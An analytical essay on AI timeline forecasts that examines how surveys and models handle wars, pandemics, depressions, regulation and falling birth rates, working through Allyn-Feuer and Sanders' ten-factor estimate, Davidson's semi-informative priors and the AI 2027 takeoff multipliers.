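Most forecasts of AI leave out wars, collapses and bans on research. Surveys of AI experts usually tell respondents to assume no such events, and people who build forecasting models often do the same. The dates they publish are conditional on that assumption, which readers often miss. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) instead multiplied the chances of avoiding war, pandemic, depression and regulation into their estimate, and arrived at 0.4%.

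### What the surveys asked

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of AI researchers and theorists in 2012 and 2013 about when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They told respondents to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

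Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg had included a similar condition in a smaller 2011 survey. Polls from 1972 and 2006, as Müller and Bostrom quote them, had no such condition.

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, used the 2012 wording but set a higher bar, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) includes the 2012 wording in both versions of the question about high-level machine intelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the same wording for the 2023 survey. For 2016, the evidence is a remark in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the 2016 and 2022 estimates both depend on this assumption.

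| Survey | Condition | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, conference participants | no global catastrophe halts progress | 2050 |
| 2012–13, four groups of experts | no major negative disruption to science | 2040 |
| 2016, machine-learning researchers | the same | 2061 |
| 2022, machine-learning researchers | the same | 2060 |
| 2023, AI researchers | the same | 2047 |

None of these questions defines "major disruption", so respondents could reasonably disagree about whether the Covid pandemic, an export ban on chips or a treaty limiting training runs counts as one.

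The 2022 questionnaire mixes conditional and unconditional forecasts, because its questions about when machines will be able to do particular jobs, and then all jobs, don't mention disruption. Answers about jobs have tended to be much later than the conditional ones. In 2016 the two kinds of question gave 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all jobs, but fear of disruption could hardly explain the 77-year gap.

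The timelines forecast published with AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, also assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no significant disruption to supply chains. Its forecasters gave a separate set of "all-things-considered" dates that adjust for geopolitics and the economy. But according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, the group's all-things-considered forecasts don't mention a possible war over Taiwan.

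### One question at a time

Forecasters have good reason to leave catastrophe out. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of the chance of nuclear war. If they all assume peace, the gap between an answer of 2035 and one of 2060 reflects a disagreement about AI rather than about the chance of war with China. Someone who studies wars can then estimate the odds of war separately. Campaigners for regulation also need a conditional forecast, because they want to know what will happen without regulation.

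The assumption that no major disruption will occur hardly matters for very short forecasts. The essay on Taiwan accepts that when many forecasters expected AI to take off in about 2027, they could reasonably ignore a war unrelated to AI. The assumption matters much more over decades. If a major disruption has a 2% chance of happening each year, the 2012 survey's assumption had a 57% chance of holding until 2040, the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and only a 28% chance of holding until 2075, the median date for a 90% chance.

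People often leave out the condition when they report the results. The abstract of Müller and Bostrom's paper gives the dates without it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the 2016 survey without mentioning it. Anyone who read only that paper would take "50% in 45 years" to include the risk of war.

Forecasts lose other qualifications in the same way. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord complains that many media outlets reported AI 2027 as a sharp prediction, though its writers meant it as an illustration. He adds that academics may intend a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. If a war delayed AI, a forecaster who had assumed peace would look wrong to most of the public.

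### Putting the risk back

A forecaster can remove the condition by combining the conditional forecast with a hazard rate and a range of possible delays. With a constant hazard rate $h$, the chance of at least one disruption in $n$ years is

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

At 2% a year, the chance over ten years is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or 18%.

It would be a mistake to cut the forecast by 18%, though. A disruption makes a milestone miss a deadline only if it comes before the milestone and causes a long enough delay. Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the milestone arrives in year $x$ if nothing goes wrong, $F(T)$ the chance that it arrives by year $T$ if nothing goes wrong, and $L$ the length of the delay. Then the unconditional chance of reaching the milestone by year $T$ is

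$$G(T)=F(T)-\sum_{x=1}^{T} f(x)\,\bigl[1-(1-h)^x\bigr]\,P(L>T-x)$$

For each year in which the milestone might have arrived, the calculation multiplies the chance of arrival that year by the chance that a disruption came first and by the chance that the delay runs past the deadline, then adds the results for all the years.

Suppose that without disruption a milestone is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 20 years, so it has a 50% chance of arriving within ten. Suppose also that half of all disruptions delay it by two years and half by ten.

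| Assumption | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|
| No disruption | 50% |
| 2% a year, with the delays above | 47% |
| 10% a year, with the delays above | 36% |
| 2% a year, counting any disruption in the decade as failure | 41% |

At 2% a year, the median date moves back by only about nine months. The last row shows how much a forecaster can exaggerate the effect by multiplying 50% by the 82% chance of a decade without a war, because that counts wars that start after the milestone has arrived and delays too short to push the milestone past the deadline. The 10% row, where the correction is large, is closer to what some forecasters imply for a war over Taiwan.

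A quicker way to find the average delay is to multiply the chance of a disruption before the milestone by the length of the delay it would cause. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2047. If the chance of a disruption is 2% a year, the chance of one by then is 38%. With an average delay of six years per disruption, the milestone would come a little over two years later on average. By comparison, the survey's date moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

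The delay can be estimated from past disruptions or by asking researchers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked researchers how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with fewer inputs. The median answer was 30% less with half the researchers and 40% less with half the funding. The first figure means that ten years with half the usual number of researchers would leave AI three years behind. This implies an exponent of about 0.5 in the ideas equation, close to the 0.6 used earlier for duplicated work. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because about 70 people answered each question and "progress in AI capabilities" is vague.

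The formula also assumes that the hazard rate is constant and doesn't depend on AI. But rapid progress in AI could make a war more likely, and a war could speed up some AI research. The conversion would also count the risk twice for any respondent who ignored the instruction and already allowed for a war.

### The ten factors

Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who had a doctorate in semiconductor physics, worked at OpenAI. They wrote their paper for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. The contest's judges put the probability of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

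The contest defined AGI as AI that companies can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that the systems must be in use at scale by 2043, and called it "transformative AGI". An AI that did all office work but no physical work would not qualify, nor would one that could do every task but was too expensive.

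They listed ten things that must go right and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had gone right. To show that their method could also produce high probabilities, they repeated the exercise for 2100.

| What must happen | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns skills faster than humans do | 40% | not needed |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 75% |
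| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The least familiar kind of delay is the one caused by AI itself. In this hypothetical scenario, an early AGI, brilliant but expensive, advises humans to slow down because the next system could be dangerous to both the AGI and humans.

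For 2043, the chances of avoiding derailment by war, pandemic and depression multiply to 60%. Including regulation and AI-caused delay lowers this to 38%. The five technical factors multiply to about 1.1%, which would be the forecast if nothing could derail progress. The derailment factors cut that estimate by a little under two thirds, much less than the technical factors do. A reader who rejected all the derailment figures would still get an estimate far below the judges' range.

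### How war came to 70%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they were not experts on war and relied on other people's forecasts. Six superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) had put the chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan at 14% within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding one for 15 years is $0.86^3$, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance of conflict.

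Polls of international relations experts led to a much higher estimate. In three yearly polls, 6%, 11% and 7% of respondents predicted that China would use force within a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the average, 8%, as a yearly risk and calculated a 71% risk over 15 years. This inference is weak, because the share of experts who predict a war isn't the probability of one. If every expert thought the risk was 30%, none would predict a war, and this method would give a risk of zero.

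They also found forecasts of 20% to 45% for a global war by about 2043. Because they had lived through decades of relative peace, they leaned towards lower figures of about 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 37%. They raised this to 40% because a country that saw a rival close to AGI might attack before it was too late.

Finally, they gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI past 2043. Multiplying 40% by 75% gives a 30% chance of derailment, which leaves the 70% in the table. The 75% depends on their belief that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come in the last five years, so a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the deadline. In a later reply to a reader, one of them suggested that losing Taiwan's chip factories might have only a 50–50 chance of delaying it past 2043.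 With 50% in place of 75%, the war factor would be 80%.

They built the other estimates similarly, but with less evidence. For depressions, they counted one that slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, which gives a 10% chance over 20 years. They assumed that half of such depressions would cause a long enough delay. Their evidence was that American patent applications fell by over 40% in the Great Depression and did not regain their peak until the 1960s, though they noted that people kept inventing throughout the 1930s.

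They started from an 18% chance of a pandemic like the 1918 influenza within 20 years. They cut this to a 5% risk of derailment because they thought that medicine would improve and that many pandemics would not delay AI for long. They then added another 5% for engineered diseases.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected that a war or a depression only makes AGI harder to build, so it makes no sense to multiply by the chance of avoiding one. The two authors replied that their figures already allowed for this. Each figure is the chance that an event will not delay AGI beyond 2043, and they expected most wars, pandemics and depressions not to delay it that long.

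That answers the objection as far as the arithmetic goes, but a fixed deadline still ignores how long a delay lasts. A war that delayed AGI from 2042 to 2044 would count as a complete failure, just like a war that ended research for good. In the table for 2100, the chance that war does not derail AGI rises from 70% to 90%, even though there are 57 more years in which a war could start. Most delays would be over well before then. A forecaster who wants to know when AGI will arrive, and not just whether it will arrive by a given date, needs the length of the delay, which the paper doesn't estimate.

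AGI that arrives early would also avoid most of the risk. If the annual risk of war is constant, a 40% chance by 2042 means about a one-in-six chance by 2030. AGI that would otherwise arrive in 2030 would miss the deadline only if a war before then delayed it by more than a decade, so the war factor would be close to 100%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this, and tell readers who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially.

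Another complaint was that the disasters are not independent. The First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War were arguably part of one causal chain, so multiplying separate risks may count the same bad future several times. The authors replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent to them, and that they had tried to estimate each risk assuming the others did not happen. If they succeeded, multiplying is correct even if the risks are linked. But they took most of their figures from general forecasts, which don't exclude years that also had a war or a depression.

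Even so, correcting for this would raise the final answer from 0.4% to only about 0.7% at most. In that extreme case, the other four derailments would happen only in futures where the most likely one also happened, so the chance of avoiding all five would be 70% instead of 38%.

One critic found a more awkward inconsistency. The estimate for war depends heavily on Taiwan's share of chip production, but an earlier step in the list already assumes that the world has expanded chip production massively, presumably in many countries, which should make Taiwan matter less. One of the authors called this a great criticism and agreed that they might have relied too much on where factories were in 2023.

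The same critic argued that if the first five steps were completed by 2043, they would very likely be completed only just before then. That would leave very little time for anything to derail AGI afterwards, so the chance of derailment should be far below the paper's 62%. The authors replied that the derailments come before transformative AGI. The first five factors give the chance of developing it if nothing derails progress, and the other five give the chance that nothing does. So the 1.1% is a conditional forecast of the usual kind, and multiplying it by 38% makes it unconditional.

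The objection that changed the result most was that the paper lists only bad surprises. A race between governments, an economic boom, or an expensive AGI that turned out to be good at science could offset such setbacks. The critic gave each a 5% chance as an illustration, so the chance of at least one is about 14%. Adding this to the paper's estimate gives a probability of about 14% for AGI by 2043, more than 30 times the original figure. With a 1% chance for each, the total would still be about 3%.

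The authors agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would produce much higher numbers. America's wartime research office is an example of a shock that sped up some technologies. But the critic also admitted that the comparison is not symmetrical. If AGI is decades away, a short war can easily prevent an already unlikely early success, while a boom would have to save decades of work to bring it about early.

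Critics also thought the technical factors were too closely related to multiply safely. Better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper operation and better robots may all be parts of one trend. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew the danger and mention Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each of six stages and multiplied them, although a candidate who had survived five would surely have had better than even odds in the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided this mistake by estimating each factor on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone well. Whether they adjusted enough is a matter of judgement. It matters far more than any correlation between disasters, because the technical factors account for most of the reduction in the final probability.

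### The technical estimates in late 2026

Several of the technical figures look too low after three years of progress. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that the necessary algorithms would be developed at 60% and wrote that no one knew how to build them. As of December 2026, leading models can often handle day-long software tasks, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The question remains open because these models do not yet do nearly all valuable work, but 60% is now hard to defend.

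The 16% for cost has held up worst. It was based on an estimate that the human brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations per second. MIRI's researchers assume in their draft agreement that an Nvidia H100 chip performs about $10^{15}$, so matching one brain would take 100,000 to a million chips. Running a leading model takes only a few. For the tasks that these models do well, the brain estimate is therefore too high by a factor of roughly ten thousand or more.

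The paper allowed for a very large error, giving an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much computing as the brain. Current models are near or beyond the low end of that range. Critics pointed out in 2023 that AI already matched people at some visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing power the brain estimate implied. The authors replied that they had never thought AI would need to simulate neurons precisely, and that they expected early AGI to be expensive and uneven.

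AGI being cheaper to run also makes the 46% for chips and power look low. The forecast put the chance of making enough chips at 98% if AGI needed up to 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which factories cut chips), but below 1% if it needed a billion.

The other two technical factors are harder to judge. They gave fast learning only 40% because many skills require practice in the real world, where a thousand copies of an AI can't practise a thousand times as fast. Their example was self-driving cars, which learned more slowly than teenagers despite huge investment. Software and mathematics are unusually easy to practise because a computer can often check the answer. Success there is weaker evidence that AI can quickly learn plumbing or surgery, and weaker still that companies can make cheap robots.

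The 2016 survey's technical forecast was wrong in the same direction. Grace and colleagues report a median of 43 years, or until about 2059, before AI could routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. AI is already proving theorems of that standard, though people still usually choose the problems. An error of around 30 years is much larger than the delay most disruptions in this history would explain.

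If the five technical factors were now 90%, 80%, 80%, 60% and 80%, their product would be 28%, compared with 1.1% in 2023. With the paper's derailment figures, the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 would be about 10%. With the milder figures from its table for 2100, which may suit an earlier arrival better, it would be about 20%. The derailment factors removed less than one percentage point from the original estimate, but here they would remove between 8 and 17. Estimates of war and regulation would therefore affect the forecast much more than they did when the technology itself seemed very unlikely.

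## Counting researcher-years instead of calendar years

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders split the path to AGI into steps and judged how hard each would be. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), tried to avoid such judgements. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and learned each year only how much research people had done and that AGI did not exist yet. He asked how likely this person, in 2021, should think it was that AGI would exist by the end of 2036. His definition of AGI also required that it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

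A forecast can account for a war if it counts researcher-years instead of only calendar years. Sixteen calendar years will pass between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036 even if a war closes every laboratory, but the closures would reduce the number of researcher-years in that period.

### Learning from failure

Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Every failure is a reason to lower the estimate of that chance. The French mathematician Laplace worked out a simple version of this problem. If somebody knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past $N$ days, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it will rise tomorrow at $(N+1)/(N+2)$, which is the share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

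Nobody built AGI in any of the 64 years from 1957 to 2020, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about 20% by 2036. Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, and ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly.

He therefore lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

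| Input | What it means | Laplace's rule | Davidson's main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | chance that the first trial succeeds | 1/2 | 1/300 for a calendar year |
| Virtual successes | how slowly the estimate falls as failures add up | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | when failures begin to count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial | the unit of effort | a calendar year | a year, 1% more research or 1% more compute |

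Virtual successes are the imaginary successes in Laplace's rule. The more of them a forecaster assumes, the less each failure lowers the forecast. A forecaster who starts at a probability of 1/100 and sees 100 failures will drop to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of $1/X$, the chance that the next trial succeeds after $n$ failures is $1/(X+n)$. The chance that the next $m$ trials all fail is then

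$$\frac{X+n-1}{X+n}\times\frac{X+n}{X+n+1}\times\dots\times\frac{X+n+m-2}{X+n+m-1}=\frac{X+n-1}{X+n+m-1}$$

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

$$\frac{m}{X+n+m-1}$$

For $X=300$, 64 failures and 16 more years, this is $16/379$, or about 4%.

Leaving out the 64 failures would raise the answer to only 5%. Decades without AGI are weak evidence against getting it soon if one never expected it to come quickly. Davidson points out that a much lower figure requires believing that AGI looked hundreds or thousands of years away before anyone had tried to build it.

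### Where the 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input, and it is largely a guess. Davidson based it on four groups of comparable achievements, giving most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but they all succeeded, so he allowed for the failures missing from the list. A probability of 1/300 gives AI researchers a 25% chance of success within a century.

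The best data are on famous mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolved about 1 in 170 each year, but he thought these were the least like AGI. The other two groups gave only upper limits. For example, if history contains two technological changes as large as AGI would be, the yearly chance should be below about 1 in 130.

He considers anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable, which gives between 1.5% and 9% by 2036. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, the choice of comparison groups makes a very large difference to the conclusions. (The guide also gives his preferred first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually the result for 2036.)

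### Three kinds of trial

The weakness of counting calendar years is clearest when the start date is very early. People have always wanted to automate their work, so one could argue that the search for AGI began in 5000 BC. Counting every year since then as a failed trial cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. But hardly anyone did research in most of those years. When Davidson weights each year by world economic growth, the years before 1956 count as 220 modern years, and the estimate rises to 2.7%. This weighting is close to measuring effective research time, with economic growth as a proxy for research input.

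His second kind of trial is a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. A trial therefore takes 10 researcher-years when the field has completed 1,000, and 1,000 when it has completed 100,000.

The reason for using percentages comes from the ideas equation. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work ($l=1$), adding up progress over time gives

$$A^{b}\propto R$$

where $A$ is the level of the technology and $R$ is total researcher-years. Each 1% rise in $R$ therefore improves the technology by the same percentage. Davidson assumes that equal percentage improvements are equally likely to produce AGI, so equal percentage rises in total research must be too.

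He also considered treating each researcher-year as a trial. With an exponentially growing workforce, this would concentrate most of the probability in a few decades. After a thousand years of failure, forecasters would also be as hopeful about the next year as they had been at the start, which he finds unreasonable.

To convert the 1/300, he assumes a typical research field grows 4.3% a year, as American research did from 1930 to 2014. If AI had grown at that rate, the two kinds of trial would give the same forecast. The number of AI papers had been growing about 11% a year, so he assumes AI research completes trials about two and a half times as fast as a typical field. That growth rate is uncertain, and other sources suggested rates from 3% to 21%, which would put the chance of AGI by 2036 between 3% and 11%.

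The third kind of trial is a 1% rise in the most compute anybody has used to develop a single AI system. Davidson set its first-trial probability in several ways. One assumes that doubling total research advances AI as much as about five doublings of compute. He based this on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for one image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total research roughly doubled. Others use rough estimates of the computation in a human childhood or in all of animal evolution.

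| Trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The central estimates get higher further down the table mainly because research and compute were growing quickly, so more trials fit into the same 16 years. When he combined all three and assumed a 10% starting chance that AGI is impossible, he got 8% overall. His most cautious and most aggressive inputs gave 1% and 18%.

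### A war on each clock

A war changes the count differently for each of the three kinds of trial. Suppose a war stops all AI research for four of the 16 years, and work then resumes where it left off.

If total researcher-years grow 11% a year, the number of 1% rises in 16 years is

$$\frac{16\,\ln 1.11}{\ln 1.01}\approx 168$$

With only 12 years of growth, the figure is 126. The table applies the same war to each clock, using Davidson's central inputs. For compute, it uses the method tied to researcher-years and the lower of his two spending forecasts. Together, these give 7% rather than 15% without a war.

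| Clock | Trials without war | Trials with war | Chance of AGI by 2036 without war | Chance with war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 16 | 16 | 4% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 168 | 126 | 8% | 6% |
| Compute | 772 | 579 | 7% | 5% |

In the first row, every calendar year counts as a trial. Davidson's definition is slightly better, because he counts only years with a sustained research effort. If the war stopped research completely, he would count 12 trials and get about 3%. But if it removed 90% of researchers and the rest carried on, he would presumably still count 16.

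Counting researcher-years also shows that a slow recovery can eliminate more trials than the war itself. Suppose the war takes up the first four of 16 years. If the number of researchers then immediately returns to where it would have been without the war, the field completes about 157 trials over the 16 years, 11 fewer than it would have without the war. If the field instead resumes at its pre-war size, it completes 126, a further loss of 31.

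The compute clock moves forward only when a training run uses a record amount of compute. A government that seized its country's chips for one enormous training run could move this clock forward during a war, even if the seizure stopped everyone else's research. Researchers who spent the war finding better algorithms on old chips would not move it. The researcher clock ignores compute, so in a war over Taiwan it would keep running at full speed while researchers waited for chips. Davidson suggested combining labour and compute in one kind of trial but left this for future work.

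A calendar count can also mislead forecasters after the war, because they will treat the lost years as evidence that AGI is hard. Counting four lost years as failures hardly changes an estimate that began at 1/300, but over longer periods the mistake can be serious, as the count from 5000 BC shows.

### Objections to the trial model

Each research result builds on earlier ones, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. The model instead treats research as a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success, which, taken literally, makes the first year the most likely one for AGI to be built.

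Davidson agrees that the early probabilities are too high, but argues that this hardly affects the forecast for 2036. To check, he supposed that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own trials, and kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same. The chance by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. When he had researchers complete the steps in order, the yearly probabilities after about 50 years were within a factor of two of the simple model's. The results stay close because his isolated forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, and there could be only one.

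The reply is much weaker once somebody knows what is missing. Under Laplace's generous rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20% if one achievement is missing, but only 0.8% if three independent ones are. Davidson deliberately left such knowledge out because people disagree about what is missing.

The objection matters more for wars than for his original question. In the trial model, every 1% of research is worth the same, even if it comes from a laboratory whose results all the others need. A forecaster can use the model to estimate how much research a war prevents, but still has to consider which research that is.

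Critics might object that the method would also give a respectable chance of finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be very different. Alchemists started centuries ago, few people still work on the problem, and most experts think it is impossible. Most experts consider AGI feasible, however, and the human brain shows that general intelligence can exist.

A more damaging limitation is that the method doesn't account for what AI can already do. In 2021 this made the near-term probabilities too high, because existing systems were plainly far from AGI. Davidson calculated that ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 would cut his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

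By late 2026, the missing evidence points the other way. Leading models' success on day-long software tasks is much better evidence about AGI than the number of years without it. Training compute has also grown faster than he expected. In his lower spending forecast, the largest training run would use about 2,200 times as much compute in 2036 as in 2020. At the fivefold yearly growth given in the International AI Safety Report, that increase would take less than five years. His probabilities are therefore best read as a record of what a careful outsider could have believed in 2021, although the choice between counting calendar years, researcher-years or compute matters as much now as it did then.

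### When the number of researchers keeps falling

Low birth rates could reduce research more gradually than wars do, over centuries. A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) cites United Nations figures of 1.8 for the United States, 1.7 for China, 1.4 for Japan and 1.3 for Italy and Spain. Economists usually assume that the world's population will grow or level off, but Jones asked what would happen to technology if the population kept shrinking.

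In his simplest model, everybody has some chance of finding new ideas while working, and technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks at a rate $h$ per year, research input relative to today is $e^{-ht}$. All the research that people will ever do is then

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\,dt=\frac{1}{h}$$

years' worth at today's level. With a decline of 1% a year, the whole future contains 100 years of progress at the present pace. If technology now raises incomes by 1% a year, they will eventually level off at about 2.7 times what they are today.

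The same result applies to researchers alone if they remain a constant share of the population. A milestone that needs $R$ research years then arrives after $-\ln(1-hR)/h$ calendar years, provided $hR$ is below 1. The table gives some examples.

| Research years needed | Years to wait if researchers decline 0.5% a year | Years to wait if they decline 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33 | 36 |
| 50 | 58 | 69 |
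| 90 | 120 | 230 |
| 100 | 139 | never |

A one-off loss of researchers, however large, delays a distant milestone but does not rule it out as long as the survivors keep working. In Jones's model, even a small constant population would go on adding ideas, and only a continuing decline limits how far knowledge can grow. Such a decline is hard to notice in time because it looks like a minor delay for the first few decades.

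The limit is lower if ideas get harder to find. With values of $b$ between 2 and 3, based on studies of past research, Jones finds that incomes would end up 60% to 90% above today's instead of 170%. That is about 46 to 62 years of growth at the present 1% rate, compared with 100 in the simple model.

The percentage trials used for AGI are even more sensitive to a decline. Suppose the number of AI researchers had grown 11% a year until 2020 and then fallen 1% a year forever. By the formula for researcher-years, only about 245 more trials would ever take place, fewer than in 24 years of normal growth, and the chance that anyone would ever build AGI would be about 11%. This example is extreme, because a field as attractive as AI could keep growing for decades by taking people from other work.

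In *The End of Economic Growth?*, a set of slides responding to Jones, Kortum (2022) argues that "we hardly tap the potential ingenuity already on Earth". Many people who could have become inventors never get the chance. Jones makes a similar point about talent missed in China and India and among women, in an abstract reproduced in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*.

Using that talent would raise the level of research without stopping the decline, as Kortum acknowledges, but it would delay its effects. If the share of people doing research doubled while the population shrank 1% a year, the number of researchers would take 69 years to fall back to today's level. The total research still to come would double, from 100 years' worth at today's rate to 200. A few such improvements could delay the problem for longer than anyone can usefully forecast.

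### How much innovation is left?

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates when the same worry might come true. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, which has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. He expects population to peak in about 30 years and the economy to shrink with it, until innovation almost stops. It would restart only well after birth rates recovered, plausibly many centuries later.

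To measure what remains, he asks how long an economy that kept growing would take to produce as much in total as the shrinking one ever will. Starting from the same size, an economy that doubles every $D$ years produces an amount proportional to $D(2^{T/D}-1)$ in $T$ years. One that halves every $H$ years produces an amount proportional to $H$ over its whole future. Setting the two equal gives

$$T=D\,\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{H}{D}\right)$$

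Adding the 30 years of growth before the peak gives his estimates:

| Children per woman | Time for population to halve | Innovation left, in years of normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |

(The last row seems to treat two children per woman as replacement, while the others use 2.1. With 2.1 throughout, a rate of 1.68 would halve the population in about 93 years and leave 85 years of innovation.)

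In the middle case, technology would stall at about the level it would have reached in 2097 if growth had continued. Hanson thinks this estimate is slightly optimistic, because a real economy would slow down before it peaked.

Hanson's years count for more than the research years in Jones's simplest model because each contains the output of a growing economy. By the same assumptions, 73 years of normal growth contain as much total output as about 254 years of an economy that stays at today's size. Anyone comparing the two estimates has to convert them first. If progress depends on total output, Hanson's unit has the advantage of already allowing for ideas getting harder to find, because he compares two economies that have made the same total effort.

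The link between economic size and innovation is the weakest part of the argument. One reader of the post replied that innovation had made population growth possible, not the reverse, and that better institutions could support more innovation with a tenth of the people. Hanson thinks governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation with little success. Both could be partly right, but Hanson's estimate would be much too low if even one large reform worked.

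AI could break the link between the number of people and technological progress. Jones says his results are not a forecast and that AI might produce enough ideas to keep growth going with fewer people. Hanson also accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing workers and researchers, but he thinks building it in time would be quite a challenge.

That pessimism looks much less convincing in late 2026. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, several years before his assumed population peak. Even if the decline began today at 1% a year, it would delay a milestone 30 research years away by only about six years. AI forecasts for the next few decades can largely ignore falling birth rates, unless something else delays AI first. Hanson warned that policies to slow AI would make his deadline harder to meet. A 40-year halt would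 end after his population peak, when there might be fewer people each year to resume the work.

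## Human-only research years in the AI 2027 forecasts

Once AI does much of the research, the number of researchers no longer measures how much research gets done. Forecasters can instead estimate how long human researchers would take without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used this method in *Takeoff Forecast* for the AI 2027 scenario, which their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published.

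The AI 2027 forecasts measure research in human-only years. A human-only year is a year of work by a fixed number of human researchers with a fixed supply of chips and no AI help. The progress multiplier is the rate at which algorithms improve with AI help divided by the rate without it. At a multiplier of 5, one week with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The multiplier corresponds to $r(t)$ in the formula for effective research time, and human-only years are the research years that accumulate.

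| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only years to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | does the coding for AI research as well as the best human coder, 30 times faster | 4 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | does all AI research as well as the best human researcher, 30 times faster | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | exceeds the company's best researcher by twice as much as that researcher exceeds the median one | 95 | 250 |
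| Artificial superintelligence | exceeds the best professionals by a similar margin at every cognitive task | | 2,000 |

A company must also be able to run 30 times as many superhuman coders as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power.

### From human-only years to months

Kokotajlo and Lifland counted from March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in their scenario, and assumed no growth in training compute after that. If research moved at a constant five times the human-only pace, the four years of human-only research needed to reach a superhuman AI researcher would take 0.8 calendar years, or about ten months.

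But the AI improves along the way, so the multiplier should rise from 5 towards 25. They assumed an exponential rise. If the multiplier grows exponentially from $m_1$ to $m_2$ as researchers work through $H$ human-only years, the calendar time is

$$T = H\,\frac{1/m_1 - 1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

With $H=4$, this gives 0.4 years, or just under five months.

| Step | Constant multiplier | Rising multiplier |
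|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 9.6 months | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 9.1 months | 3.6 months |
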